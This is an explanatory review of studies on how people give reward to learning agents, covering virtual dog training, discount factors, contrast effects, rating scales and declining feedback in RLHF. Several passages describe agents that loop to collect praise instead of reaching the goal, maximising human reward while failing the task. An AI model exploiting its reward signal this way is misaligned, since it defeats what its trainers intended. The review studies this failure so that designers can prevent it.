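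That analysis covers only one of the two remedies, since a teacher can also punish the step back more severely. But the dogs kept looping, so whatever punishment people added wasn't enough. The participants had little time to work out what was going on, though, whereas dog owners have months. Participants could give at most 100 scores, over ten days of up to ten steps each, and nobody had told them how the dog learned.

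### The teacher who could train every learner

Ho and colleagues tested whether the reward-maximising dogs simply learned too slowly for ten days of training. They simulated 1,000 teachers for each algorithm, with one of two fixed ways of scoring.

The incentive teacher rewarded the dog only for entering the house from the path, and punished it for stepping into the garden or backward along the path. This teacher successfully trained all six algorithms within the limits of the experiment, including the two that treat feedback as a signal. Punishing backward steps probably mattered for those two. Elsewhere in the paper, a teacher who rewards only the goal and punishes only the garden gives this kind of learner too little information to work out the route.

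The signalling teacher marked each step as correct or incorrect and gave the highest reward at the house. It worked well mainly with the action-signalling learners. Among the reward maximisers, the neutral model-free dog did noticeably better than the rest, again because it explored less. The human teachers' results were much more like this teacher's than the incentive teacher's.

The garden task could therefore be taught, and the algorithms could learn it. The failure came from pairing a teacher who rewards correct steps with a learner that maximises its total reward. However, the simulations don't show how hard it would be for a person to learn the incentive strategy. The team had also chosen the learners' starting values partly by checking that simulated teachers could train them.

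### Why engineers made their agents short-sighted

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, came to the same problem from engineering. They noticed that earlier systems trained by human reward all discounted the future heavily. Several had used a discount factor γ of 0.7 or 0.75, and TAMER in effect uses 0, whereas γ is rarely below 0.9 with a hand-written reward function. One robotics project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its full value.

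Their explanation begins with how generous people are with reward. Knox and Stone added up the positive and negative reward that 46 people had given while training agents in two earlier experiments. Twenty-seven trained agents to play Tetris, and 19 trained agents on mountain car, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Forty-five people gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

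When most feedback is positive, some loop of actions is likely to have a positive total reward. If the task is episodic, meaning that it ends at the goal and nothing afterwards counts, then reaching the goal stops the agent from collecting more reward. At γ = 1, a loop with any net gain has infinite value, which exceeds any finite reward at the goal. At γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth about 50. A short-sighted agent avoids getting stuck in the loop because it gives future praise too little weight.

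Knox and Stone tested this on mountain car by fitting a reward model to each of the 19 trainers' scores. They then had a new agent learn from each model for 4,000 attempts, at 15 different discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Yet all 19 agents collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so they were succeeding at the algorithm's objective while failing at the task the trainers wanted done. However, the trainers had originally scored agents that used γ = 0, and they might have scored a far-sighted agent differently.

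A second experiment removed that doubt by having people train the far-sighted agents live. Participants from Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. They pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. The team's algorithm, VI-TAMER, fitted a model to these scores and recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, so that poor results wouldn't simply reflect poor planning. Training stopped once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

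After exclusions, 42 people remained, split among discount factors (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Success fell as γ rose. Robots with γ = 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than those with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), but not detectably more often than those with γ = 0.7. Thirty-five of the 42 people gave scores that contained at least one loop with a net gain. With seven to ten people per group, the experiment clearly shows the decline in success but can't locate the γ at which it starts.

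Unlike Ho and colleagues, Knox and Stone found that people's feedback did vary with the learner. At γ = 0, every trainer gave more reward than punishment, but at 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment. One person training a robot with γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Both findings can be true because Knox and Stone compared all the rewards in a session with all the punishments, while Ho and colleagues looked only at scores for correct steps. A robot that wanders about gives its trainer more to punish, so people may have punished bad steps more often without rewarding good ones any less. Even among the trainers who gave mostly punishment, half still created a loop with net positive reward.

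### What the short-sighted agent never learns

An agent with γ = 0 compares only the scores for the currently available actions. A reward at the goal affects only the last step, so the trainer can't leave the agent to find its own route and must give feedback on every choice. State training is especially unhelpful here. If "forward" and "back" both earn +0.5, the dog has no reason to prefer either.

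Knox and Stone measured part of this drawback in a version of the maze where far-sighted robots could learn (described below). They gave two new problems to the robots that had mastered the route.

In one test, the robot started from each of ten squares off its usual path. Of the 19 successful robots with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. In the other test, an obstacle blocked the usual route just before the water. Nine of the 19 found a way round, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The far-sighted robots had apparently learned something about where the water was, as well as which steps their trainers liked. They may also have visited more of the maze during training, which would have helped in the first test.

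### Making the goal a way back to the start

In that version of the maze, the task never ended. When the robot reached the water, it reappeared at the start, so reaching the goal no longer stopped it from collecting reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a continuing task.

The dog on the last path tile shows why this helps. Suppose the house leads straight back to the start, each path step earns +0.5 and γ = 0.9. Going in is now worth about 6.45, because the dog gets its treats and can then earn more reward on further walks. The back-and-forth loop is still worth 1.05, and even a state trainer's loop, with +0.5 in both directions, is worth only 5.

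In a continuing task, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy, so a trainer's overall generosity doesn't change which policy is best. In an episodic task, adding a positive constant favours policies that take longer. Loops can still cause harm in a continuing task. The dog goes in because a full walk earns an average reward of 0.625 per step, more than either loop. If a teacher's praise for a loop averaged as much per step as the walk and its treats, the dog would again have no reason to go home.

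Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form, with 107 people after exclusions. Success no longer fell as γ rose from 0 to 0.99, and full success was most common at 0.99. They describe this as the first successful case of far-sighted learning from live human reward.

This result depended on a maze small enough for the algorithm to keep every square's value up to date. In larger tasks, an agent usually has to concentrate on states near its current position, so Knox and Stone tested a planner that did the same. Its robots took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. The likely reason is again that people give mostly positive scores. All values start at zero, so familiar squares come to look better than unexplored ones, and the robot stays near them. Changing the task to a continuing one gave this planner no clear advantage. Knox and Stone therefore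 recommend short-sighted learning for current applications and leave longer horizons to further research.

A trainer could also try to prevent loops by giving only negative scores, so that the robot hurries to finish. This works if the only way to finish is to succeed. Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water. In the episodic version, falling into the pit also ended the attempt, so a robot that received only negative scores would do best to jump in.

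In the episodic version of the pit experiment, robots were more likely to reach the water at least ten times with the planner that concentrated on nearby squares than with VI-TAMER (p = 0.04), even though that planner was worse at maximising reward. Knox and Stone suspect that it did better because it was less likely to find the loops. Only 14 to 16 people trained each kind of robot, but the result matches Ho and colleagues' garden experiment, in which the dogs that planned best were the hardest to get home.

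## Does the same action earn the same feedback in different contexts?

The loops in the garden and the maze can trap an agent even when its teacher scores every step by a fixed rule. But teachers often don't follow a fixed rule. A dog's owner may praise a slow detour in the first week of training and scold the dog for the same detour in the third week.

She could have several reasons. The dog may have improved, so she now expects more of it. She may have just watched a neighbour's dog do the walk perfectly. Or the training app may have replaced its slider with two buttons, so a step she would have scored just above zero now has to be "good" or "bad". *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) similarly splits the state in which a person gives feedback into the states of the agent, the person and the interface. It adds that current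 RLHF systems often fail to model such context. A designer needs a record of the agent's past behaviour to correct for its improvement, and a record of what the owner watched to correct for the influence of the neighbour's dog.

### The same step after bad, passable and good walks

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether an agent's earlier behaviour changes the score people give its next step. Participants from Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The instructions described their dog as "bad", "alright" or "good" at this after earlier training, and participants saw examples of all three. Bad dogs walked straight across the green. Alright dogs avoided the green by going left, then up and on to the goal, but took longer than necessary. Good dogs took the shortest route that avoided the green.

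Each dog then walked to the goal three times, and the participant scored every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero. On the first two walks, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the condition. On the third, it always took the alright route, regardless of the feedback it had received. The comparison uses the scores for the first step of the third walk, when every participant saw a dog leave the same tile in the same direction.

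| First two walks | Condition | Mean score | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Improving | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | Steady | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | Degrading | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Scores in the improving condition differed from those in each of the other two (p < 0.01 after correction), while the steady and degrading conditions did not differ detectably from each other. The evidence that people actually rewarded the step after bad behaviour is weaker, because it rests on a planned one-sided test with Z = 1.71. A two-sided test would have given a p of about 0.09. People in that condition also disagreed with one another. At least half of them gave the step 24 or more, but the mean was 9.8, so the other half must have averaged about −4 or lower.

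A reward function has to give the dog's step to the left the same score in all three conditions, but no score can be positive for the improving dog and negative for the steady and degrading dogs. If people's feedback had differed only in size, say 40 in one group and 10 in another, a designer could have assumed that some people push the slider further than others and rescaled each group. But multiplying by a positive number can't change a score's sign. More data wouldn't help either, because the reward function's inputs are identical in all three conditions.

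The reversal can be deliberate. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that behaviour analysts teach trainers to reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then punish it once the learner can do better. The action's advantage also changes from positive to negative as the learner improves.

The steady condition fits less well. These dogs repeated what they had done twice before, so someone who only compared a dog with its own past should have scored the step near zero, but it received the lowest mean of the three. By then, participants had already scored this route twice without the dog responding, which may have made them stricter.

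Participants learned about their dog from both the label and the walks, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Someone told that a dog is bad may be pleased by any sensible step, whereas an ordinary trainer has to form that impression from the dog's behaviour and may be slow to do so. Neither the published paper nor the preprint by MacGlashan and colleagues, which reports the same figures, gives a sample size. The means, standard deviations and test statistics suggest roughly 20 people per condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cites the work as showing that the same action may receive different feedback at different levels of competence. That is a fair summary, but the direct evidence is for one step in one gridworld.

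### Trainers who thought they were watching a recording

An older experiment seems to point the other way. According to *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), people's feedback in that experiment differed little whether they thought they were teaching a learner or critiquing "a fixed performance". That would suggest that people score the action and pay little attention to who performs it.

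In *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), students at the University of Texas at Austin watched a TAMER agent play Tetris and pressed one key for good placements and another for bad ones. Repeated presses made the feedback stronger, up to 4 in either direction. The 27 people in the teaching group knew the agent was learning from them. The 30 in the critiquing group believed they were commenting on a recording, but the agent was learning from their feedback too.

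The two groups gave feedback about equally often over 720 time steps, and their agents went on to clear similar numbers of lines in test games. This was contrary to the team's leading hypothesis, that people who knew they were teaching would give much less feedback once the agent played reasonably well. Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which showed that the data on feedback frequency were 4.67 times as likely if the groups did not differ as under a standard range of possible differences. For the agents' performance, the factor was 4.28.

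Neither measure shows whether the same placement earned praise at one stage of training and a scolding at another, because Knox and colleagues didn't compare the sign or size of feedback for matching actions. The phrase "fixed performance" is also misleading, because the critiquing group had heard that they were watching a recording of an agent learning. Both groups could therefore have judged each placement against the agent's current skill. The result is evidence about whether people respond more or less often when they believe they are teaching, and it is compatible with the reversal that MacGlashan and colleagues found.

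A second Tetris experiment did vary the agent's behaviour. One group trained agents that always made the placement they rated highest. The second group's agents chose worse placements whenever their trainer gave feedback less often. The third group's agents also chose worse placements at times, but in response to the feedback of a trainer in the second group, so their own trainers had no influence over it. Across all 79 people, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. In a smaller analysis of 36 people whose agents had learned to play well, the second group gave feedback more often than the first, though only at p < 0.1. This is weak evidence that capable trainers may give more feedback when an agent behaves poorly. In the full sample, the agents that sometimes chose worse placements learned less.

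### A moderate player after a strong or weak one

MacGlashan and colleagues' participants had just watched the dog whose past behaviour was supposed to influence their feedback. They may have judged the step against what this dog usually did, or just against the last thing they saw. The second would be a contrast effect, in which a judgement shifts away from whatever came before. Psychologists have found contrast effects in essay marking, speed dating and other settings.

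Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, looked for contrast effects in ratings of agents that play Atari games. Each participant watched two recordings, each of one complete game with the score hidden, and rated them from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The study compared ratings of a moderate player, which scored about half of what a fully trained agent could reach. One group first saw a weak player, which scored about 10% of what a fully trained agent could reach, and another group first saw a fully trained player. A control group saw two moderate players, and the analysis used its ratings of the first.

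The team ran six trials with 150 recruits each. It dropped people who wrongly answered questions about the task, which left 658 of the 900 in the analysis, with 31 to 41 per condition.

In all three games (Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout), people rated the moderate player higher after seeing a weak player and lower after seeing a strong one. Estimating roughly from the test statistics, a randomly chosen person who had seen the weak player would rate the moderate player higher than a randomly chosen control participant would about two times in three, counting ties as half. With no effect, that figure would be one in two. People who had seen the strong player gave the lower rating in about two of three such comparisons with the control group.

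One small flaw in the comparison is that control participants were giving their first rating of the session and everyone else their second, so practice could have shifted the scores. But practice alone couldn't raise ratings in one group and lower them in the other.

In Pong, the advantage of following a weak player remained when people could see the game score, which might have anchored their judgement. The penalty for following a strong player was no longer statistically clear (p = 0.07). The contrast effect also appeared when the judged player came from 60% of the way through training instead of 40%, but it was not detectable at 80%. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the 80% player was hard to tell from the fully trained one, and they leave open whether the effect had really gone.

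Contrast effects don't explain all inconsistency. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), near-identical stretches of play received very different scores at different moments. But contrast effects could also explain the dog experiment. Earlier researchers attributed such feedback to the agent's changing policy. Ramesh and colleagues describe it as susceptible to a cognitive bias, while MacGlashan and colleagues see useful information about whether the learner is improving. A designer would want to remove a bias but keep the information. To distinguish the two, a researcher could show people a bad dog and then have a *different* dog, introduced as competent, take the middling step. If people still praised it, they would be reacting to the contrast and not to the second dog's progress.

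### A simulated trainer who grows stricter

To see what such ratings might do to a learner, Ramesh and colleagues trained agents on artificial feedback for 10 million time steps. They multiplied the game's own reward by a factor that began at 1 and fell as the agent's best score rose:

$$R_h(s_t,a_t)=L(C_t)\,R_e(s_t,a_t)$$

$R_e$ is the game's reward, $C_t$ is the best score so far and $L$ is the factor, always between 0 and 1. $L$ fell linearly or exponentially, depending on the version, and the simulated trainer updated it at every new record, every 2 million steps or only once, halfway through training. The table gives average scores near the end of training for the normal reward and two of the six altered ones.

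| Game | Normal reward | One linear cut, halfway | Exponential cut at every record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | −6.8 |
| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 43.8 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 239.7 |

The largest loss Ramesh and colleagues report is 98%, in Breakout. Frequent or steep cuts lowered scores the most. But with a single gentle cut, scores were higher than with the normal reward in all four games, and twice as high in Beam Rider. Biased feedback is unlikely to be that helpful, so some of the differences in the table may just reflect variation between training runs.

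The simulated trainer's standards only rise, whereas people in the rating study became more generous after watching a weak player. Because $L$ is never negative, the simulation also never turns a reward into a punishment, which was the most troublesome part of the dog experiment. The simulation is therefore better evidence about learning from a trainer who grows steadily stricter than about contrast effects.

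### Two buttons or eleven numbers

A person can also score the same behaviour differently when neither the agent nor the order of its actions has changed. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had 90 people rate 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. The last 100 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order. The team gave participants no hint of this, and three robotics experts who saw the clips beforehand didn't notice. Half the participants clicked "good" or "bad" after each clip, and the other half chose a whole number from 0 to 10.

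| Scale | What counts as agreement | Agreement with own earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same button | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% |

So people changed their minds about nearly one clip in four, even with two buttons and a very simple task. Yu and colleagues conclude that the longer scale is about as consistent as the shorter one if small mismatches don't matter. But the percentages aren't directly comparable, because a person clicking at random would repeat the same button half the time but land within two points of an earlier number only about 40% of the time. Compared with random clicking, the longer scale does slightly better at a tolerance of two points, though the 40% figure assumes that people use all eleven numbers equally often, which they don't.

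Many people's average scores also changed between the two halves. The change was more than about a twentieth of the scale for 74 of the 90 participants, upwards for 48 and downwards for 26. The two halves differed significantly for 15 people who used buttons and 27 who used numbers, even after correction for the number of tests. The robot behaved identically in both halves, so the change came from the raters.

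Differences between people were larger on the longer scale too. On average, a participant's scores differed significantly from those of 58% of the others in the button group and 84% in the number group. A 6 from one person can therefore mean something quite different from a 6 from another.

A learner can recover some of this information. STEADY, a filter built by Yu and colleagues, sorts one person's scores into a higher and a lower group, treats them as good and bad, and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong in their group. Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's scores and ran it on the real robot, where the total task reward could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on the filtered scores earned 4.22 more on average than agents trained on the button presses, and 5.12 more than agents trained on the raw scores minus five.

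A method that compared each score with the person's recent average did worse than one that always drew the line between good and bad at five, so letting the line vary doesn't by itself explain STEADY's gain. How STEADY weights the scores may matter as much as where it divides them.

Yu and colleagues changed how many answers people could give, whereas Ho and colleagues changed only the labels on the dog slider, from shocks and biscuits to scolding and praise, and found no detectable difference. Feedback can also depend on whether people rate options or choose between them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, review older experiments in which people chose one option but rated the other higher. In their own analysis of two datasets of people's judgements about language models, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict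 on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. That figure may overstate the effect of inconsistency, because removing raters also changes whose values the majority represents.

### A reward model that never sees the context

Suppose a designer collects scores for the dog's step to the left from equal numbers of people in the improving and steady conditions. Their averages are 9.8 and −18.3. A reward model that receives only the state and the action must give every copy of this step the same prediction, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean:

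$$\frac{9.8+(-18.3)}{2}=-4.25$$

The result is a mild punishment that suits neither group. A bad dog that finally avoids the green would be punished for a step that people in the bad-dog condition tended to reward.

The sign of the prediction also depends on what share of the scores comes from each condition. If a share $p$ comes from the improving condition, the model predicts $28.1p-18.3$, which is positive only when $p$ is above about 0.65. A designer who collected most scores early in training would conclude that people like the step, but collecting most of them later would lead to the opposite conclusion.

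This needn't harm the dog if every other choice looks even worse. But averaging can also reverse the order of two choices. Suppose that while the dog is bad, people give the detour 10 and crossing the green −10. Once the dog is competent, they are stricter and give the detour −18 and crossing −38. A bad dog mostly crosses the green and a competent one mostly takes the detour, so suppose nine in ten of the crossings happen early and nine in ten of the detours happen late. The detour then averages −15.2 and crossing the green averages −12.8. An agent that maximises the model's prediction would therefore cross the green, even though people prefer the detour by 20 points at both stages.

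The same averaging can affect comparisons between two answers from a language model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgements shift under stress, and write the preference that reaches the reward model as

$$\bar p(y\succ y'\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\,[\,p_s(y\succ y'\mid x)\,]$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability that a rater in state $s$ prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for the prompt $x$, and the average is over the states in which people gave labels. If those states vary independently and centre on a stable preference, their effect shrinks as the number of labels grows. But if one state stays common and pushes judgements in the same direction, extra labels only estimate the shifted average more precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but have no new data on how often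 raters shift in this way.

A designer can weaken contrast effects by showing recordings in random order, so that no behaviour regularly follows a strong or a weak one. Random order does much less to reduce the effect of the learner's competence on ratings if raters can still tell how skilled each agent is, because unskilled agents produce most of the unskilled actions.

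## Why do people reward less as training goes on?

People praise a dog less once it has walked the path perfectly for a week than they did for the same steps while it was still learning. They may be giving smaller rewards or giving feedback less often, and the literature tends not to distinguish the two. Only the size can change if people have to rate every step with a slider. If they can choose whether to press a key, and every press counts as +1 or −1, it is mainly the frequency that can change.

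When people reward an agent less often, they can appear to be giving it smaller rewards. Suppose ten people score an agent every day, eight with +1 and two with −1, for an average of 0.6. If six of the satisfied people stop scoring, two scores of +1 and two of −1 remain, and the average drops to 0, even though nobody has changed their mind. Something like this happened to Cobot, the program in LambdaMOO, when satisfied users stopped scoring it.

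### Smaller rewards for the same steps

To measure the size of the feedback alone, Ho and colleagues had people train a single dog in the nine-tile garden over several "game days", scoring it after every step. The experimenters had scripted the dog's moves so that it made mistakes at first, improved over the first few days and then walked to the house without a mistake. On a later day it walked the six-step loop through the garden, so that the team could add up the scores for that loop. Participants didn't suspect the script. In Experiment 2a they rated the dog's responsiveness at 3.45 out of 5 on average, and nobody chose "not responsive at all".

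| | Experiment 2a | Experiment 2b |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 37 | 41 |
| Perfect days before the loop | 2 (Days 6 and 7) | 7 (Days 5 to 11) |
| Daily change in reward for a correct step | −0.034 (SE 0.009) | −0.047 (SE 0.007) |
| Reward for a correct step on the day of the loop | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Total for the loop, with 95% confidence interval | +0.67 (0.31 to 1.06) | +0.19 (−0.17 to 0.55) |

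The "correct steps" here are the three before the house. In Experiment 2b, feedback fell by 0.047 a day from Day 2 to Day 12, a total of 0.47, which is about the distance between treats (+1) and praise (+0.5) on the slider. On Day 12, people were still giving close to ordinary praise.

Smaller rewards for correct steps are enough to explain why the loop's total was lower in 2b. Three rewards of 0.65 add up to 1.95 and three of 0.43 add up to 1.29, a larger gap than the one between the two loop totals. A rough calculation from the totals' standard errors puts their difference at 1.8 standard errors, so the comparison doesn't firmly establish that five more perfect days lowered the loop's total. People also varied a lot. In Ho and colleagues' 2015 report of Experiment 2a, 24 of 37 people still gave the loop scores that added up to more than zero.

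Whether the decline helps a reward-maximising dog depends on how much the dog discounts future rewards. In the earlier example, the dog on the last path tile gets a scolding of −0.25 for stepping back and a treat of +1 for entering the house. Suppose praise for stepping forward has now dropped from 0.5 to 0.43. At a discount factor of 0.9, stepping back and forth forever is worth 0.72, down from 1.05. That is less than the treat, so the dog goes in. At 0.99 the loop is still worth 8.8, so the dog keeps pacing.

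In Experiment 2b, people slowly lowered their rewards, including the one for entering the house. A teacher trying to get rid of loops would have quickly cut the rewards along the way and left the reward for entering the house unchanged.

### Fewer responses when people can stay silent

The largest study of optional feedback took place in a science museum in Amsterdam. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 train a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario Bros. Visitors trained for up to 15 minutes, in groups of up to four family members or friends, and pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The researchers kept the data of 498 visitors.

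In all four versions of the experiment, the number of time steps with feedback rose early in training and then dropped sharply. Earlier TAMER studies had also found plentiful feedback at the start and very little later on. People may have got tired. The team's later analysis used about 207,000 key presses, or roughly 400 per person, about one every two seconds for a full session.

It is less clear that visitors stopped because they were satisfied, since their agents did not improve steadily. At first people taught Mario to run right, which finishes the level and earns 100 points. Later, many wanted him to do something more elaborate, such as picking up mushrooms, which earns no points. They had to untrain the running first, and the agents' game scores fell for a time. A trainer who wants to teach a new behavior has a reason to stop rewarding the old one, regardless of the agent's skill or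 the trainer's boredom.

Li and colleagues hoped that facial expressions could replace the missing key presses. They filmed everyone and trained a neural network to tell from the video whether a press was positive or negative. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The network was right 66% of the time for people who knew only about the keys, and 78% of the time for people who had also been told that the agent would use their expressions and who were competing with their families.

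However, the network's input covered only the second before and the second after each key press. The analysis therefore left out the periods when people had stopped pressing, when their faces might have shown whether they were content, bored or just concentrating.

### Skill, weaning or boredom

Three common explanations are that the agent has improved, that the teacher is weaning it off rewards, and that the teacher is tired or bored. For the slider experiments, they predict different outcomes when a well-trained dog starts making mistakes, as it did at the end of Experiment 2b.

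| Why rewards fell | Steps into the garden on Day 12 | Correct steps by a worse dog on Day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| The dog has improved | Normal punishment | Larger rewards again |
| The teacher is weaning it | Normal punishment | Larger rewards, if she goes back to an earlier lesson |
| The teacher is tired or bored | Weak punishment | Rewards as small as before |

Improvement can explain the decline only if teachers notice it, and they did. Participants rated the dog's ability after each day, and their ratings correlated with its true ability at about 0.95 in Experiment 2a and 0.93 in 2b. Asking for daily ratings probably made people pay more attention to ability than they otherwise would have. They were worse at judging the dog's improvement since the day before, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.49. These figures are less certain because the 2015 paper gives 0.85 for the same people in Experiment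 2a.

A puzzle for this explanation is that in 2b the dog's rewards kept falling after its ability stopped changing on Day 5. This may be because teachers could see only the dog's walks, and each perfect walk made them more confident that it had fully learned the task. A dog that picks the right step nine times in ten still walks perfectly on about two days in three, so one perfect walk is weak evidence that it has fully learned. Such a dog would walk perfectly seven days in a row only about one time in twenty, so a run of that length is much stronger evidence.

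Other experiments give mixed support. In the study by MacGlashan and colleagues, trainers gave a middling step lower scores if the dog had already done as well or better. They had watched only two earlier walks, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the lower scores. The results of Experiments 3a to 3c, in which the dogs really learned, fit less well. The action-signalling learners got home more often than the reward maximisers, so their rewards for correct steps should have fallen faster, but Ho and colleagues found no detectable difference between the six types of learner in how those rewards changed from day to day. All six did learn to stay on the path, so their teachers may have regarded those steps as mastered regardless of how often the dogs got home.

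Praising a skilled learner can also backfire. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people who thought a teacher knew their ability responded badly to praise and well to criticism, presumably because praise for something easy suggests low expectations. Teachers who have learned this from other people might also hold back praise when training a dog.

The 2015 paper suggests that at least some teachers were weaning the dog off rewards. The instructions gave them a reason to do so, by telling them that their bonus would depend on how the dog did alone in three tests after training. A teacher who expects the rewards to stop might well want the dog to get used to that beforehand. This would be easy to test by telling half the participants that they could keep rewarding the dog during the tests. If weaning drives the decline, that group's rewards should fall less.

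Of the possible explanations, fatigue has the least direct evidence in the slider experiments. By the morning of Day 12, a participant in 2b had given at most 52 scores, far fewer than the museum visitors gave. Seven identical walks could still be dull, and bored participants may have given smaller rewards because the slider started in the middle, at "doing nothing", and moving it a short way took the least effort.

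The scores on Day 12 count against this, because people were evidently still willing to drag the slider a long way when they saw a reason to. The loop totalled +0.19. The three correct steps added up to about +1.3, so the other three must have totalled about −1.1. If people gave the dog nothing for coming back out of the garden, they gave each of the two garden steps about −0.55, which is slightly worse than a scolding.

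On Day 13 the dog got worse and chose the right step a little less than half the time. The paper describes this day in its methods but reports rewards only through Day 12. A rebound in rewards on Day 13 would have favoured improvement over fatigue as the explanation, but not conclusively, because a dog that suddenly makes mistakes is also more interesting to watch. A stronger test would give the trained dog to a fresh teacher who has seen a record of its progress, since fatigue could not explain small rewards from that person.

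In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no study that had tried to quantify the bias from fatigue in reinforcement learning. They cite survey research, which finds that people answer quite differently late in a long task and that tired respondents choose answers that spare them further work. One such habit is to give the same answer every time. If a tired teacher did that on a slider, her scores would become less varied but not necessarily smaller. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that people gain experience during the task, so late feedback may be better informed even if it is less careful.

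### What keeps people giving feedback

There is some evidence that the design of the interface affects the decline, which suggests that the agent's skill isn't the only cause. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) had 20 university students help an agent with mountain car. Ten gave evaluative advice, pressing a key to approve or disapprove of the car's last action. The other ten gave what the paper calls informative advice, pressing a key to tell the car to accelerate left or right next. Everyone had half a second per step to respond, and could choose not to.

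| Compared with approving or disapproving, people who told the car what to do | Test |
|---|---|
| Gave advice on more than twice as many steps | p = 0.037 |
| Responded to almost twice the share of steps | p = 0.11 |
| Were almost twice as accurate | t = 14.6 |

Bignold and colleagues count all three differences as significant because they set the threshold at 0.1146, citing their small sample. That number is exactly the p-value of another of their comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference in response rate would not be significant. Response rate is the better measure of engagement because it accounts for how long each person's training lasted.

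Timing may explain much of the gap in accuracy. In mountain car, the best direction usually stays the same for several steps, so an instruction that arrives one step late is usually still right. But a late "wrong" is applied to a different action, which may have been a good one. Timing may also affect engagement if people give up when they seem to have no effect. The car followed an instruction at once, while approval only slightly changed its estimates. People who gave instructions also tended to rate the car as better at following their advice (p = 0.1146). Sophie's teachers in the simulated kitchen similarly stopped clicking on objects when it didn't seem to work.

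The experiment shows how easy it is to confuse the effects of the learner's skill with those of the trainer's fatigue. Participants ended a session when they thought the car had learned the task or when they got tired of helping, and the published comparison of advice doesn't separate these two groups.

Asking teachers for more feedback can make them less attentive. Bignold and colleagues recount an earlier study in which teachers grew bored and frustrated with a learner's repeated questions. Some said that they began to "turn their brain off" or lost track of what they were teaching.

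Another approach is to show trainers how the agent is doing. Li and colleagues report that in their earlier work, people gave more feedback and trained better agents when they could see how their agent ranked against other people's. In the museum, everyone saw a bar chart of their own agent's scores, and about half the visitors also saw a leaderboard with the names and scores of others in their group. Visitors with the leaderboard seemed to give more feedback during the first 1,000 time steps, but the difference was not significant. Their agents performed better, most clearly among the best ones. Feedback still dropped sharply in every group, so neither the bar chart nor the leaderboard prevented the decline. Because everyone saw the bar chart, we can't tell from this study what effect it had.

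### When success looks like deterioration

A learner that takes each score at face value cannot tell whether a lower score means "you've got this now" or "that was less good than last time". Between Day 5 and Day 11 of Experiment 2b, the dog repeated the same perfect walk, but the reward for each of its three correct steps fell by 0.047 a day. Its total reward for those steps therefore fell by about 0.85, nearly as much as if its teacher had replaced one "good dog" with a "bad dog". Anyone judging the training by total reward would conclude that something had gone wrong.

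Smaller rewards don't change what the dog does as long as every alternative looks worse, but an alternative it hasn't tried lately can come to look better. Suppose that early on, when any progress was welcome, the owner gave a slow detour 0.6. The dog then found the correct step, which earned 0.9, and never took the detour again. Now the reward for the correct step falls by 0.047 a day, as in 2b. If the dog learns like a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.5 that considers only immediate rewards, its estimate for the correct step drops to 0.57 on the eighth day. Its estimate for the detour is still 0.6, so it goes back to the detour, even though its owner has praised the correct step every day.

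Rewarding less often can do more damage, depending on how the software treats steps without feedback. If the owner gives +0.5 for only one correct step in five and the program counts the rest as zero, its estimate of the reward for a correct step drifts towards 0.1. The museum's version of TAMER avoided this by not learning until the next key press.

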